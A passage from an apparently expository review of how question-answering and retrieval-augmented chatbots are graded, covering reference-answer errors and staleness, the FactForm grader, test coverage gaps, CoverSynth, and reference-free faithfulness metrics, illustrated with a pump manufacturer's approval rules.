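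List-style questions made up 20.6% of the rejected answers. Some of these questions have many valid answers. Asked for an example of a government monopoly in the United States, a model can correctly name the Postal Service even if the reference list omits it. Others have a fixed set of answers, but the reference includes only some of them, such as six of the strict nature reserves in the Philippines. The language-model graders accepted only about half of the rejected answers in this group, because recognizing paraphrases does not help when the correct answer is missing from the list. *Bathys* (2026) describes a similar case from BrowseComp, a test for agents that search the web. The reference answer to one question is the actor Rishi Kapoor, but Matthew Modine also fits the question as written.

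The remaining 14% came from ambiguous questions and wrong references. One reference gave K'iche' instead of Mestizos as the largest ethnic group in Mexico. Such mistakes are common enough that *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt a widely used test of short factual answers, partly to fix noisy and incorrect labels.

Tests based on written rules, which are closer to the work of a company's chatbot, have the same problem. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) examined a set of tax questions whose reference answers came from a program. The models' instructions set a minimum of zero for one line of the calculation, but the program left this limit out. Restoring it changed 27 of 300 reference answers, so a model that followed the instructions correctly would have been marked wrong on those questions.

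References can also go out of date. If the pump maker extends its approval period to 24 months and nobody updates the test set, a chatbot that reads the new manual fails and one that reads the old manual passes. A better grader would not fix this, because the error is in the reference. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) therefore sorts each apparent failure into one of three groups: a wrong answer, a correct answer that the grader rejected, and a defective question or reference. A company could do the same with its chatbot's failures before changing the chatbot.

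### How often rejected answers are correct

Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) measured these errors with current models in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*. In a pilot study, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3-8B were told to give only concise answers to questions from three public test sets. Two people labelled 180 answers, and a third settled disagreements. Of the 141 answers that were clearly right or wrong, 115 were correct. Exact match rejected 48 of the correct answers (42%) and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. Containment rejected only 19 correct answers but accepted 2 wrong ones.

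Such errors can lead to bad decisions about a system as well as low scores. A model can state how likely its answer is to be correct, and developers often adjust these confidence figures using graded answers. They keep the adjustment with the lowest Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated confidence and a label of 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one. For two confidence rules *a* and *b*, Feng and colleagues show how far a grader's scores shift the comparison away from the human one:

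Δ_grader − Δ_human = −2 Σ w × (p_a − p_b) × (s − Y)

When a grader rejects a correct answer, the Brier score favours the rule that gave the answer less confidence. In one case, the model's raw confidence in a correct answer was 1.00, and an adjusted rule gave it 0.72. Scored against the human label of 1, the raw confidence had the lower penalty, 0 against 0.08. Exact match marked the answer wrong, which changed the penalties to 1.00 for the raw confidence and 0.52 for the adjusted one.

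In the pilot study, the rules selected using exact match looked 0.239 better than raw confidence by exact-match labels but were 0.103 worse by human labels. In a system that shows an answer only if its confidence is at least 0.8, the selected rules would have withheld 57 more correct answers per 100 answers and only 8 more wrong ones. On 255 new questions, the selected rules were only 0.017 worse than raw confidence by human labels, a difference that could be due to chance.

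Feng and colleagues then ran a larger test of graders on answers from EVOUNA, the dataset from *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023). It contains answers from five older systems to Natural Questions and TriviaQA questions, each labelled for whether it agrees with the references. Feng and colleagues drew 998 answers to questions they had not used before, about half of the answers labelled correct in EVOUNA, and scored them with nine graders before any person labelled them for this test.

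People then checked 400 of the 998 answers. These were all 167 on which FactForm, Feng and colleagues' grader, disagreed with an LLM judge, and 233 drawn at random from the rest. The results were weighted to represent all 998 answers. Two annotators saw only the question and the answer and looked up the facts themselves. A third settled 44 disagreements between them. Of the 400 answers, 272 were correct, 112 were wrong, and 16 were abstentions or impossible to decide.

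By this estimate, about 30% of the answers marked incorrect in EVOUNA were factually correct, while about 4% of those marked correct were wrong. Matching a reference answer is different from being true, and *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) recommends that test authors state which one their labels are meant to measure.

### Why a match is better evidence than a mismatch

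The difference between 4% and 30% arises because a reference list may omit correct answers. If every reference is true and fits the question, an answer that means the same as one of them must also be true, but an answer that matches none of them may still be correct. In the pilot study, all 67 answers that matched exactly were correct, but so were most of those that did not match (48 of 74).

A mismatch with the reference answer is also weaker evidence of an error when the system is more accurate. Suppose a grader rejects 20% of correct answers and nearly all wrong ones. If a system is right half the time, the grader will reject about 60 of its 100 answers, 10 of them mistakenly. If the system is right 95% of the time, the grader will reject about 24, 19 of them mistakenly. If the grader stays the same while chatbots improve, a growing share of the answers it rejects will be correct.

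A match is good evidence only if the grader recognises real equivalence and the reference fits the question. Token F1 and a cosine threshold don't guarantee that the grader recognises equivalence, and the reference "18 Monate" doesn't fit the question if the employee asks about a T7 pump.

### FactForm

Feng and colleagues designed FactForm around this asymmetry. It accepts an answer that matches a reference and looks for other evidence if there is no match. A language model writes up to three Wikipedia searches from the question alone, so the answer being graded cannot bias the search towards pages that seem to support it. The system keeps about 4,000 characters of the results, and a second call to the model condenses them into a short factual note.

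The judge then fills in a fixed form, and a program turns the entries into a score *B*. An answer that matches a reference, or is more specific and consistent with it, gets 1. Otherwise an answer gets 1 if the note supports it and 0 if the note contradicts it. If the note doesn't settle the matter and the answer differs from every reference, the judge uses its own knowledge and chooses "correct" (0.75), "unsure" (0.5) or "incorrect" (0). Answers that are less precise than the references, or that cover only part of what the question asks for, get 0.85 or 0.6 when the note is no help. A false statement about the very thing the question asks multiplies the score by 0.25. The judge also estimates the probability *h* that a careful fact-checker would accept the answer, and the final score is

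s = 0.9 × B + 0.1 × h

The table shows results on the 384 answers that people judged correct or wrong. Lenient error is a grader's average score for wrong answers, and strict error is 1 minus its average score for correct answers. Balanced error is the mean of the two. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. PEDANTS is a trained classifier based on the answer rules of quiz competitions.

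| Grader | Lenient error | Strict error | Balanced error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.010 | 0.821 | 0.416 | 0.584 |
| Token F1 | 0.069 | 0.666 | 0.368 | 0.806 |
| Containment | 0.058 | 0.284 | 0.171 | 0.829 |
| BEM | 0.395 | 0.153 | 0.274 | 0.854 |
| PEDANTS | 0.318 | 0.164 | 0.241 | 0.850 |
| LLM judge, five-point scale | 0.071 | 0.161 | 0.116 | 0.930 |
| LLM judge, score from 0 to 1 | 0.062 | 0.169 | 0.116 | 0.921 |
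| LLM judge, correct or incorrect | 0.027 | 0.198 | 0.112 | 0.894 |
| FactForm | 0.073 | 0.082 | 0.077 | 0.985 |

Exact match missed far more correct answers here than in the pilot study, probably because the systems in EVOUNA often replied in full sentences. The two trained classifiers instead gave high scores to many wrong answers. The LLM judges did much better than exact match or the classifiers but still gave correct answers 16–20% less credit than they deserved.

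FactForm halved that loss. Most of its gain came from answers that EVOUNA had marked incorrect, where its balanced error was 0.156, compared with 0.316–0.346 for the LLM judges. For example, the reference answers gave Cleveland as the largest city in Ohio, and the judge that chose between correct and incorrect rejected "Columbus". Wikipedia confirmed Columbus, and FactForm gave the answer full marks. On answers that EVOUNA had marked correct, that judge was more accurate than FactForm, with a balanced error of 0.192 against 0.244. When the references are complete and current, a simple comparison may be the better choice. It is also cheaper, at about $0.0008 per answer for an LLM judge compared with about $0.0034 for FactForm.

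The retrieved note explains only part of the improvement. Without it, FactForm's balanced error rose to 0.087, still below that of every LLM judge. Giving the same note to the LLM judges lowered their errors to 0.095–0.097. The form therefore also seems to help, by having the judge check one narrow point at a time. Retrieved notes can also cause errors. One described a gale as forces 8 and 9 on the Beaufort scale, so FactForm accepted "9" where the correct answer was 8.

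The result may also depend on the judge model. In the table, FactForm and the three LLM judges all used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Feng and colleagues repeated the test with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra. On the 285 answers that every LLM-based grader scored, FactForm's balanced error was 0.071, while the other judges' were 0.050–0.051. These were the less contested answers, and the difference could be due to chance, but FactForm's lower balanced error in the table may not carry over to other judge models.

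The test used only short English trivia questions, with Wikipedia as the only source of evidence. The chatbot's full reply about WP approvals would probably do well, because it is consistent with "18 Monate" and more specific. The T7 question is harder. If the reference is still "18 Monate" and the chatbot correctly replies "12 Monate", Wikipedia has nothing about the company's rule, so the judge has to use its own knowledge, which doesn't include the rule either. If it answers "unsure", the final score falls between 0.45 and 0.55, and a wrong reply of "24 Monate" could get the same score. The pump maker could have the grader search the company's manuals instead, but Feng and colleagues did not test this, and the grader's search could miss the T7 exception just as the chatbot's can.

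## Questions for which no reference answer exists

Even FactForm can grade only answers to questions that someone put into a test set. An employee might ask the pump maker's chatbot, "Gilt die WP-Freigabe nach einem Dichtungswechsel weiter?" (Does a WP approval stay valid after a seal change?) If nobody foresaw this question, it has no reference answer, and the chatbot's test score may reveal little about whether the reply is right.

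### What a test score says about other questions

A test score measures how well a model answers a fixed list of questions, but a company wants to know how well it will answer the questions its employees ask. NIST, the US standards institute, published a statistical guide in 2026 that distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. As the news site Executive Gov summarises it, the first is performance on the fixed list, and the second is an estimate for a broader population of similar questions. Neither measures performance on questions of a different kind.

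Suppose the pump maker's test covers the kinds of question that make up 60% of what employees ask, and the chatbot scores 90% on it. If its unknown accuracy on the other 40% is *m*, its accuracy over all questions is

accuracy = 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × m = 0.54 + 0.4m

Since *m* can be anything from 0 to 1, the true figure lies between 54% and 94%. Adding more test questions of the same kinds doesn't narrow this range. Going from 500 to 5,000 would cut the margin of error on the 90% from about 2.6 points to 0.8, but accuracy on the untested 40% would remain unknown.

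The extremes are unlikely, because a chatbot that does well on some questions usually manages some of the others. But ordinary differences between kinds of question can still make test results misleading. In the tests by Sun and colleagues, the system with keyword search got 79.4% of the basic questions right but only 44.8% of those that avoided the documents' wording. If a company tested this system only on basic questions, and its staff phrased 40% of their questions indirectly, it would measure 79.4% accuracy, but staff would get correct answers to only 65.6% of their questions.

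Klearman, Revutchi and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage, Not Averages*, give the general formula for this error:

bias = Σ (share of kind k in the test − share of kind k in real use) × average score on kind k

For the pump maker, this is (1 − 0.6) × 0.90 + (0 − 0.4) × m = 0.36 − 0.4m. The test score can be up to 36 points too high or up to 4 points too low. The error does not shrink as the test set grows.

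Klearman and colleagues found such gaps in widely used tests of search systems. In NFCorpus, a collection of medical texts, 26 topics made up 17.3% of the documents but received only 1.1% of the questions. The topic of immune cells had 122 documents and one question. They then wrote new questions for two topics that the test had skipped, and scored three search methods on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards putting relevant documents first. The search methods scored 0.80–0.87 on cancer cell lines but 0.34–0.48 on statistical methods, so nobody can tell whether an untested topic is easy or hard without testing it.

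The mix of questions can also decide which system looks better. Klearman and colleagues compared two embedding models, one from OpenAI and one from Cohere, on 1,000 random resamples of the NFCorpus questions. OpenAI's model won 32.2% of the time when every question counted equally and 63.3% when every topic counted equally. A company that hasn't launched its chatbot doesn't know which weighting better matches the questions its employees will ask.

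A Princeton University comment on NIST's evaluation guidance mentions a growing number of field reports that AI agents do worse in deployment than on benchmarks. Poor coverage is only one possible reason. Narita, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the 'Impracticality' of RAG*, warn that a high score on a conventional benchmark can mislead a company about how well a system will work for its own use. They tagged each of their 100 questions by kind of difficulty, such as whether it requires several steps of reasoning or uses different words from the document, so that a company can see where a system fails. However, the questions cover only 34 documents.

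### Finding the untested parts of a collection

Although a company can't list its employees' future questions, it can list the topics its documents cover. *CoverSynth* (Sharma, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) automates this. A language model lists the concepts in each passage. The system then links each concept to as many as 15 others with similar embeddings, and also links concepts whose passages refer to each other. A clustering algorithm divides this network into groups of closely linked concepts. In the pump maker's manual, one cluster might contain seals, gaskets and leak tests, and another approvals and inspections.

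A question counts towards a cluster if the evidence for its answer lies in a document with a passage in that cluster. The measure of missing coverage is then

untested share = clusters with no question / all clusters

Sharma and colleagues calculated this share for their own generated questions and for comparison questions about five collections. Two of the collections had no suitable existing questions, so the researchers generated comparison questions for them using *MiRAGE* (2026), a system of cooperating language-model agents.

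| Collection | Source of the existing questions | Number of existing questions | Clusters they left untested (%) | Clusters left untested by 128–150 CoverSynth questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiki pages from the synthetic company files | original benchmark | 53 | 54 | 0 |
| Legal documents | *MiRAGE* | 150 | 59 | 0 |
| IBM support notes (TechQA) | original benchmark | 374 | 31 | 18 |
| US federal regulations | *MiRAGE* | 150 | 44 | 0 |
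| Fictional company policies (RepLiQA) | original benchmark | 685 | 57 | 2 |

The existing questions left 31–59% of the clusters untested. Writing more questions does not solve this by itself, since 685 questions about the fictional policies missed over half of the clusters, while 147 generated questions missed 2%.

CoverSynth's figures are low partly because the generator deliberately spreads its questions across the documents. The measure also counts a cluster as tested after a single question. Under a stricter rule, which measures the share of documents that belong to a cluster with at least five questions, CoverSynth reached 76% on the legal documents and *MiRAGE* 99%. Clusters that employees ask about daily also count the same as clusters they never ask about, which a company could safely leave untested.

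### Questions that call for a refusal or a follow-up question

Some questions have no reference answer because the documents don't settle them. A test set can still include such questions if it records the right response, such as abstaining or asking what the user means. The two *MiRAGE* sets contain only answerable questions, so they test neither response. TechQA and RepLiQA include some human-written questions whose answers are missing from the documents, so they test abstention.

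CoverSynth creates such cases by changing one thing in an answerable question. It can ask about a detail that the documents don't contain, insert a false assumption, remove a word that the reader needs, or make a reference ambiguous. The system keeps the new question only if one model confirms that it has the intended flaw and another tries and fails to answer it. For the pump maker, deleting "WP" from the question about approvals would leave "Wie lange gilt die Freigabe?" (How long is the approval valid?). If the company has several kinds of approval, the chatbot should ask which one the employee means.

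The table shows how often three models, working as search agents in Anthropic's Claude Code program, recognised the problem with such questions about the fictional policies.

| Problem with the question | Number of questions | Haiku 4.5 (%) | Sonnet 5 (%) | Opus 5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer missing from the documents | 13 | 72 | 92 | 95 |
| False assumption | 9 | 85 | 100 | 100 |
| Missing detail | 12 | 6 | 31 | 42 |
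| Ambiguous reference | 13 | 5 | 36 | 62 |

The models usually noticed false assumptions but often treated vague questions as answerable. Each row has so few questions that one or two can change its figure noticeably. The scores also measure only whether the model classified the question correctly, so a model could get a perfect score and still ask a useless follow-up question.

### Whether generated questions resemble real ones

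The largest contrast between human and generated questions also comes from RepLiQA. Sharma and colleagues ran nine retrieval systems on both sets: keyword search, embedding search, a combination of the two, and six agents that they ran three times each. (The abstract gives the number as twelve, but the detailed results cover nine.) Every system cited every needed document in every run on 118 of the 130 human questions, or 91%, but on only 12 of the 100 generated questions. A company that compared these systems on the human questions would have found almost no difference in which documents they cited.

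Low scores on generated questions don't show that the systems would fail real users. The RepLiQA comparison concerns which documents the systems cite, not whether their answers are correct, and a question fails the test if one of the nine systems misses one document in one run. Of the 100 generated questions, 72 need more than one document, while each human question has a single supporting passage. Employees who mostly want to look up one figure would find the systems more reliable than the generated questions suggest. Sharma and colleagues state that their checks do not show whether the questions represent real user traffic.

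Generated questions were easier than human-written ones on some measures. On TechQA, the best system's score for finding the exact supporting text was 0.52 on generated questions and 0.47 on human-written ones. Opus 5 recognised 95% of the generated RepLiQA questions whose answers were missing from the documents, but only 47% of the 38 human-written ones.

Test questions written by people may be easier than real ones if the writers could see the answer. *ViDoRe V3* (Loison, Macé and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of writing questions about business and academic documents. The best search model scored 0.726 on questions by people who could see the relevant page, 0.565 on questions by people who had read only a summary, and 0.521 on questions that a language model wrote from summaries. An employee normally asks without seeing the page, so the two lower scores are probably closer to real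 use. The 91% on RepLiQA may also be too high if the people who wrote its questions had the documents open.

### What references cost and how they age

Writing more reference answers would cover more questions, but it takes a lot of expert time. Loison and colleagues report 12,000 hours of human work for 3,099 questions about 26,000 pages, or nearly four hours per question. At that rate, a 500-question test for the pump maker would take about 1,900 hours, roughly a year's work for one person. The pump maker could do it faster, because the 12,000 hours also included judging which pages were relevant and drawing boxes around the evidence. But it would still need people who know the subject. Loison and colleagues used 76 annotators with degrees and work experience in the relevant fields, and 13 senior ones to check their work.

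The effort of annotation also affects which questions stay in the set. Before the annotators started, a model searched for pages that might be relevant to each question, and Loison and colleagues dropped any question with more than 30 such pages. This kept the work manageable, but it removed broad questions that staff may well ask, such as "Which of our rules mention seals?" Open-ended questions fell from 30.3% to 24.9% of the set during the filtering, which Loison and colleagues attribute to the removal of overly vague ones.

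Language models can write references more cheaply, but the evidence they select is sometimes incomplete. When Sharma and colleagues gave Opus 5 only the passages that CoverSynth had listed as evidence, it answered 70–97% of the questions correctly, depending on the collection. Human-selected evidence had the same problem. With it, Opus 5 answered 61% of the questions correctly on TechQA and 90% on RepLiQA. Some of the wrong answers may be Opus 5's own mistakes rather than the result of missing evidence.

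Reference answers can also go out of date. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, examined questions whose answers can change over time in five public test sets from 2017 to 2023. By July 2025, between 24% and 64% of the references for these questions were out of date. One still listed China, instead of India, as the most populous country. On 17–24% of the questions, GPT-4o-mini gave a current answer that contradicted an outdated reference. These figures are approximate because the automated search that supplied the current answers was right in about 90% of the cases that people checked.

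Nobody outside the company will notice an outdated reference answer about one of its rules, and the manager who changes the rule may not know that the chatbot has a test set. The company could save the exact supporting sentence with each reference answer, as CoverSynth does, and have a program flag any question whose sentence no longer appears in the manual. This would catch a change from 18 to 24 months but miss a new memo that adds an exception and leaves the manual unchanged.

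Another option is to test the chatbot on a frozen copy of the documents, so that the reference answers always match them. The score would then show whether the chatbot reads the old rules correctly, but not whether the live index contains the new ones.

### Revising references as systems find better documents

Sun and colleagues, who treat their references as revisable, built a procedure for correcting one when a search system finds a better source than the document behind the question. It works as follows:

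1. The procedure combines the documents on record as the source of the answer (the gold documents) with those that the tested system found.
2. Three language-model judges independently classify every document as required, valid (relevant but not necessary) or invalid.
3. A majority vote decides, with a bias towards the existing record. A gold document stays unless a majority calls it invalid, and a new one becomes gold only if a majority calls it required. If even one judge's classification agrees with the original record, the procedure keeps that record.
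4. If the set of required documents changes, a new reference answer and a new list of facts are generated from the updated set. Statements that guard against specific errors carry over from the old list.
5. The procedure flags the question as corrected.

Suppose the pump maker's reference "18 Monate" came from a general page in the manual, and a search finds a service bulletin with the 12-month exception for series T7. If all three judges call the bulletin required, the new reference will probably include the exception. If two of them call it only valid, the reference stays "18 Monate", although the system that found the bulletin is not penalized for retrieving it.

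Before releasing the benchmark, Sun and colleagues ran the same check on documents from keyword search, embedding search and a searching agent. They had generated extra questions, so they discarded the ones that this check corrected and drew the final 500 from the rest. Discarding them made the remaining references more reliable, but it probably also removed many questions with scattered or competing evidence, which a company would most want to test.

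The procedure is practical because checking whether a proposed document is better than the current one is much easier than proving that no better one exists among half a million. The references should therefore improve as more systems search the collection. But a document that no system finds can never correct a reference, so both the chatbot and the test may miss a passage full of unfamiliar abbreviations. The procedure also corrects answers only to questions already in the test, so it would not help the employee who asks about the seal change.

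### The case for fixed references

On their public leaderboard, Sun and colleagues score every system against the references from the first release and save these corrections for later versions. Otherwise a system could move up the ranking because the answers had changed since its competitors were scored. To compare two systems directly, they pool the documents that both found, correct the references once, and score both systems against the result.

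Fixed references are also useful for regression testing, which means repeating a test after a change to see whether anything got worse. Suppose the pump maker switches to a new embedding model, and its correct answers on 500 test questions fall from 450 to 430. Its developers can find the cause by reading the answers that changed, which they need to do anyway because a correct reply in new words can also be marked wrong. The test doesn't need to represent every real question, because a newly broken answer is a problem wherever it occurs. A test that nearly every system passes, like the human RepLiQA questions, can still reveal a decline, though it has little room to show an improvement.

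Some reference answers are also correct by construction. *CorporateBench* generates fictional company documents from a database of facts that changes over time, so the database determines the correct answer at any date. ContinuousBench takes the same approach with invented creatures. Such tests can measure whether a system handles outdated documents correctly, with no dispute about the right answer. Real companies rarely have a complete database of their rules, and a company that had one could let the chatbot query it directly.

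Errors in fixed references affect some systems more than others. If the reference misses the T7 exception, a system that finds the exception may score lower than one that doesn't. A ranking can therefore be stable but wrong, which is a reason to publish new versions of the references from time to time.

A small sample of real questions can narrow the range of 54–94% from the earlier calculation, which no fixed test can do. Suppose the pump maker sorts a month of logged questions by kind and draws 50 at random from the 40% that its test does not cover. After the chatbot has replied, the quality department looks up the correct answers. If 35 of the 50 replies are right, *m* is about 0.70, and the estimate for all questions is 0.54 + 0.4 × 0.70 = 82%, with a margin of error of about 5 points. Nobody has to foresee these questions, but someone still has to find the right rule for each. The company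 would also need a new sample when employees start asking about other things, such as a new pump series.

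## Checking an answer against the documents it was given

The question about the seal change has no reference answer, but the chatbot's log holds the question, the passages that the search returned and the reply. Reference-free grading scores the reply using only these, so it works for questions that nobody foresaw and doesn't depend on the wording of a stored answer. Its best-known measure is faithfulness, the share of an answer's claims that the supplied context supports.

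### Counting supported claims

Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, described how a language model can compute this score. In their software package, also called Ragas, the work takes three steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into short statements.
2. A second call to the model gives it the statements and the passages, and it decides for each statement whether it follows from the passages.
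3. A program calculates the score:

faithfulness = supported claims / all claims in the answer

Ragas' documentation page *Faithfulness* scores the example answer "Einstein was born in Germany on 20th March 1879". The passage gives the date as 14 March and describes Einstein as German-born, so it supports one of the answer's two statements and the score is 0.5.

In the pump maker's case, the search might return the current manual, including the exception for series T7. The reply "Anderthalb Jahre, bei der Baureihe T7 nur zwölf Monate" makes two claims, the manual supports both, and the score is 2/2 = 1.0. The same reply had a token F1 of 0.18. If the chatbot added the unsupported claim that the approval renews automatically, the score would fall to 2/3, or 0.67.

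Some claims are harder to classify. If the manual says that an approval lapses when someone replaces a pressure-bearing part, the reply that it lapses after a seal change has support only if a seal counts as such a part. *WinSyn* (2026), an evaluation system for company question answering, gives its judge a middle category for such cases:

score = (supported + 0.5 × partially supported) / all claims

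It also tells the judge to treat common knowledge as supported, so the chatbot would not lose points for explaining that an inspection is a check.

Other packages define "faithfulness" differently. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) used DeepEval, which checks for claims that contradict the passages. Answers that a model wrote without any passages scored 0.978, higher than the 0.893–0.902 for answers based on retrieved text, because there was nothing for them to contradict. Under this definition, an answer with an invented approval period gets a perfect score if the search returns no passages.

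The log also has to contain everything the model read. In tests of *MuninAI* (2026), a research assistant that searches in several stages, an early log left out the passages from some stages. The judge could not find support for claims based on those passages, and in three separate runs the full system looked no more faithful than simple retrieval. With complete logs, it looked more faithful.

### Faithful answers that are false

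Faithfulness does not measure whether the passages themselves are true. If the search returns an old manual, still in the pump maker's index, that says 24 months, the false answer "24 Monate" scores 1.0 because the passage supports its only claim. *Orbit AI* (2026), a test of company question answering, reports correctness and faithfulness separately because an answer can have either one without the other. The table shows how this applies to the question about WP approvals.

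| Passages supplied | Reply | Right response? | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current manual | 18 Monate, bei T7 12 Monate | yes | 1.0 |
| Current manual, cut off before the exception; the employee has a T7 | 18 Monate | no | 1.0 |
| Old manual | 24 Monate | no | 1.0 |
| Blank inspection form | 18 Monate | yes, by luck | 0 |
| Blank inspection form | Dazu liegt mir keine Angabe vor (I have no information on this) | yes | 0, if the refusal counts as a claim |

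The last row is a problem for a chatbot that should abstain. Mohammadi ran Ragas on 20 replies to questions that the supplied material covered only in part. Every reply scored below 1, including the five that Mohammadi judged free of unsupported claims, and no threshold separated those five from the rest. Ragas counted "I don't have that information", advice, and arithmetic on figures in the material as unsupported claims. A chatbot that adds 18 months to September 2026 and replies "bis März 2028" could lose points in the same way.

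*Automated Call for Action* (Jurkevicius and Hsu, 2026) describes a system that writes reports on emission incidents at two coke plants of the same steelmaker and cites the conditions in their Dutch environmental permits that may apply. The conditions for both plants are in one collection and use similar vocabulary. In tests of four search set-ups on 74 incidents, between 0% and 58.1% of the reports cited a condition that applies only to the other plant, depending on the set-up, while the faithfulness of the whole report stayed between 0.79 and 0.83. The score can miss this error completely because a report that accurately quotes the wrong plant's condition is still faithful to what the search returned.

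They caught these errors by labelling each condition as belonging to one plant, the other or both, using a text rule based on plant names and the numbers of emission points. A judge then flagged any report that cited a condition with the wrong label. The set-up that reached 0% used the same labels to move the other plant's conditions to the bottom of the search results. This shows the labels worked as intended, though a report could still cite an irrelevant condition from the right plant. With similar labels for series, date and status, the pump maker could flag an answer that cites a withdrawn manual, even if the answer is faithful to it.

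### Relevance, completeness and consistency

An answer can be faithful and still miss the question, for example by describing how a works inspection proceeds. For this, Es and colleagues proposed answer relevance. A language model reads the answer and writes several questions that it could be answering. The score is the average similarity of their embeddings to that of the real question:

answer relevance = (1/n) × Σ cos(real question, generated question *i*)

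Ragas' *Answer Relevance* documentation page gives three generated questions as the default and states that the measure does not evaluate factual accuracy. "Die WP-Freigabe gilt 24 Monate" and "Die WP-Freigabe gilt 18 Monate" would lead to nearly the same questions and so nearly the same score. The reply "18 Monate" might score lower than either, because a model that sees only those two words has to guess what they refer to.

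Context relevance measures the quality of the search. A language model selects the retrieved sentences that are necessary to answer the question, and the score is their share of all the sentences retrieved. If it selects two sentences out of 40, the score is 0.05. A low score may only mean that the passages are long. The score does not measure whether the passages contain enough information for an answer. The automatic label for sufficient context from Joren and colleagues addresses that, also without a reference answer.

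Some checks need no language model. Kazemi, Saad and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Layer Reference-Free Completeness Framework for Retrieval Tuning in ESG KPI Extraction*, counted how often a system gave a usable answer to 29 questions about each of 300 sustainability reports. Simple rules excluded empty replies, refusals, and replies without a digit where the question asked for a number. Retrieving more and longer passages raised the share of usable answers from 48.7% to 73.2%. But when three other language models checked a sample against the original reports, they agreed on 25 answers, judging ten incorrect and only six correct. Choosing a system by its share of usable answers could therefore reward one that guesses. The digit rule would also reject numbers written in words, such as the German "anderthalb Jahre" (a year and a half).

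A consistency check compares a model's answers to the same question asked several times. It uses an idea from SelfCheckGPT, an earlier method, that a model repeats facts it has good grounds for and varies what it invents. Without the manual, the pump maker's chatbot might say 12 months once and 24 months the next time, and the disagreement would show that it was guessing. With the old manual in its input, it would probably say 24 months every time. Consistency checks therefore catch guesses that vary but miss errors that the model repeats from a bad source.

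### Agreement with human judgments

Automatic scores agree fairly well with people's judgments of whether the passages support an answer. Es and colleagues tested Ragas on easy contrasts drawn from 50 Wikipedia pages about recent events. For each page they had two answers to a question, one that ChatGPT wrote using the page and one it wrote without the page. The Ragas faithfulness score picked the same answer as human annotators in 95% of cases, while asking ChatGPT directly for a faithfulness score from 0 to 10 matched them in only 72%. Answer relevance matched the annotators in 78% of its comparisons and context relevance in 70%.

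More recently, *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) compared a GPT-5.1 judge with two experts on 50 answers to questions from three public test sets. The experts scored each answer's faithfulness from 0 to 1, and their scores had a correlation of 0.96 with each other and above 0.77 with the judge's. *The Coverage Illusion* (2026) found a lower rank correlation of 0.59 between a judge and three annotators on 100 answers from a working RAG system. Nearly all of those answers were faithful, with an average human rating of 4.78 out of 5, which left little variation for the judge to match.

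Subtle errors are harder to detect. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao et al., 2025) compared automatic detectors with human labels on four sets of summaries. The best detector averaged 77.4% balanced accuracy (the mean of its accuracy on faithful and on unfaithful summaries), compared with 50% for guessing. On the most difficult set, which contains articles that earlier detectors had disagreed about, no detector exceeded 68.8%. When Tamber and colleagues also gave the judge nine other summaries of the same article, with the errors that people had marked in them, the best judge reached 84.0%. Similarly, a company could give its judge old answers about the same manual with the experts' corrections.

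Agreement is much weaker when people judge whether the answer is right, which is what a company wants to know. Li, Liu and Gao (2024) reported early evidence of this in *GRAMMAR*, where they tested two checks on 198 examples from an engineering company. The answers came from a system with embedding search and GPT-3.5. For the consistency check, they generated four more answers to each question and accepted the original only if it agreed with all four. In the table, precision is the share of accepted answers that were correct, and recall is the share of correct answers that the check accepted.

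| Check | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ragas faithfulness | 19 | 92 |
| Consistency across repeated answers | 15 | 50 |

Only 19% of the answers that passed the faithfulness check were correct. Li and colleagues suggest that the system often gave replies that fitted the retrieved text but did not answer the question. This share also depends on how often the system is right. If a check accepts 92% of correct answers and half of wrong ones, 65% of the answers it accepts are correct when half of all answers are correct, but only 17% when one in ten is. The 19% is therefore not an estimate for a current chatbot, which makes fewer mistakes and would have a stronger model as its judge. It also comes from a preliminary test in a paper that promoted grading with references.

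*Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts* (Brabant, 2026) found the same gap with other software. It tested metrics from four libraries, Ragas, DeepEval, RAGChecker and Opik, on a system for the French telecoms company Orange. Employees wrote 96 questions about 479 business documents. Two evaluators rated each reply from 1 (off topic) to 5 (factual, relevant and with the right amount of detail), and their ratings correlated at 0.85. The four metrics for faithfulness or hallucination correlated only weakly with these ratings. Brabant expected this, because those metrics don't use the reference answer. RAGChecker's metrics, which compare each claim in the reply and the reference answer, correlated very strongly.

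Brabant warns against reading too much into the strong correlations. One of RAGChecker's search metrics had a correlation of nearly 0.7 with human ratings of the final replies, which is higher than a measure of search alone could plausibly reach. The metric may partly reflect how hard each question is. A metric that measured only difficulty would correlate with the ratings but give every system the same score, so it couldn't be used to tell which of two chatbots is better. The weak correlations are more informative, because a metric that barely follows the human ratings can't replace them. The exact figures are uncertain because they come from only 96 questions and one system.

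### A judge for support cases

One response is to give the judge more than the question and the passages. *Case-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation for Enterprise-Scale RAG Systems* (Chhabra, Medrano and Verma, 2026) describes a judge built for technical support at Dell. It also receives the case description and the conversation so far, so it can detect when a reply recommends a step the customer has already tried. The judge scores each reply on eight dimensions from 0 to 1 and combines the scores in a weighted sum.

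| Dimension | Weight | What the judge checks |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | 0.20 | whether the passages support the claims |
| Retrieval correctness | 0.15 | whether the passages contain the needed facts |
| Context sufficiency | 0.10 | whether they cover all the evidence required |
| Helpfulness | 0.15 | whether the reply is clear and the user can act on it |
| Answer type | 0.10 | whether the reply diagnoses, instructs or asks back, as the case requires |
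| Identifier integrity | 0.10 | whether commands, IDs and file paths are intact |
| Issue identification | 0.10 | whether the reply addresses the right problem |
| Resolution alignment | 0.10 | whether the steps respect the constraints and are likely to solve the case |

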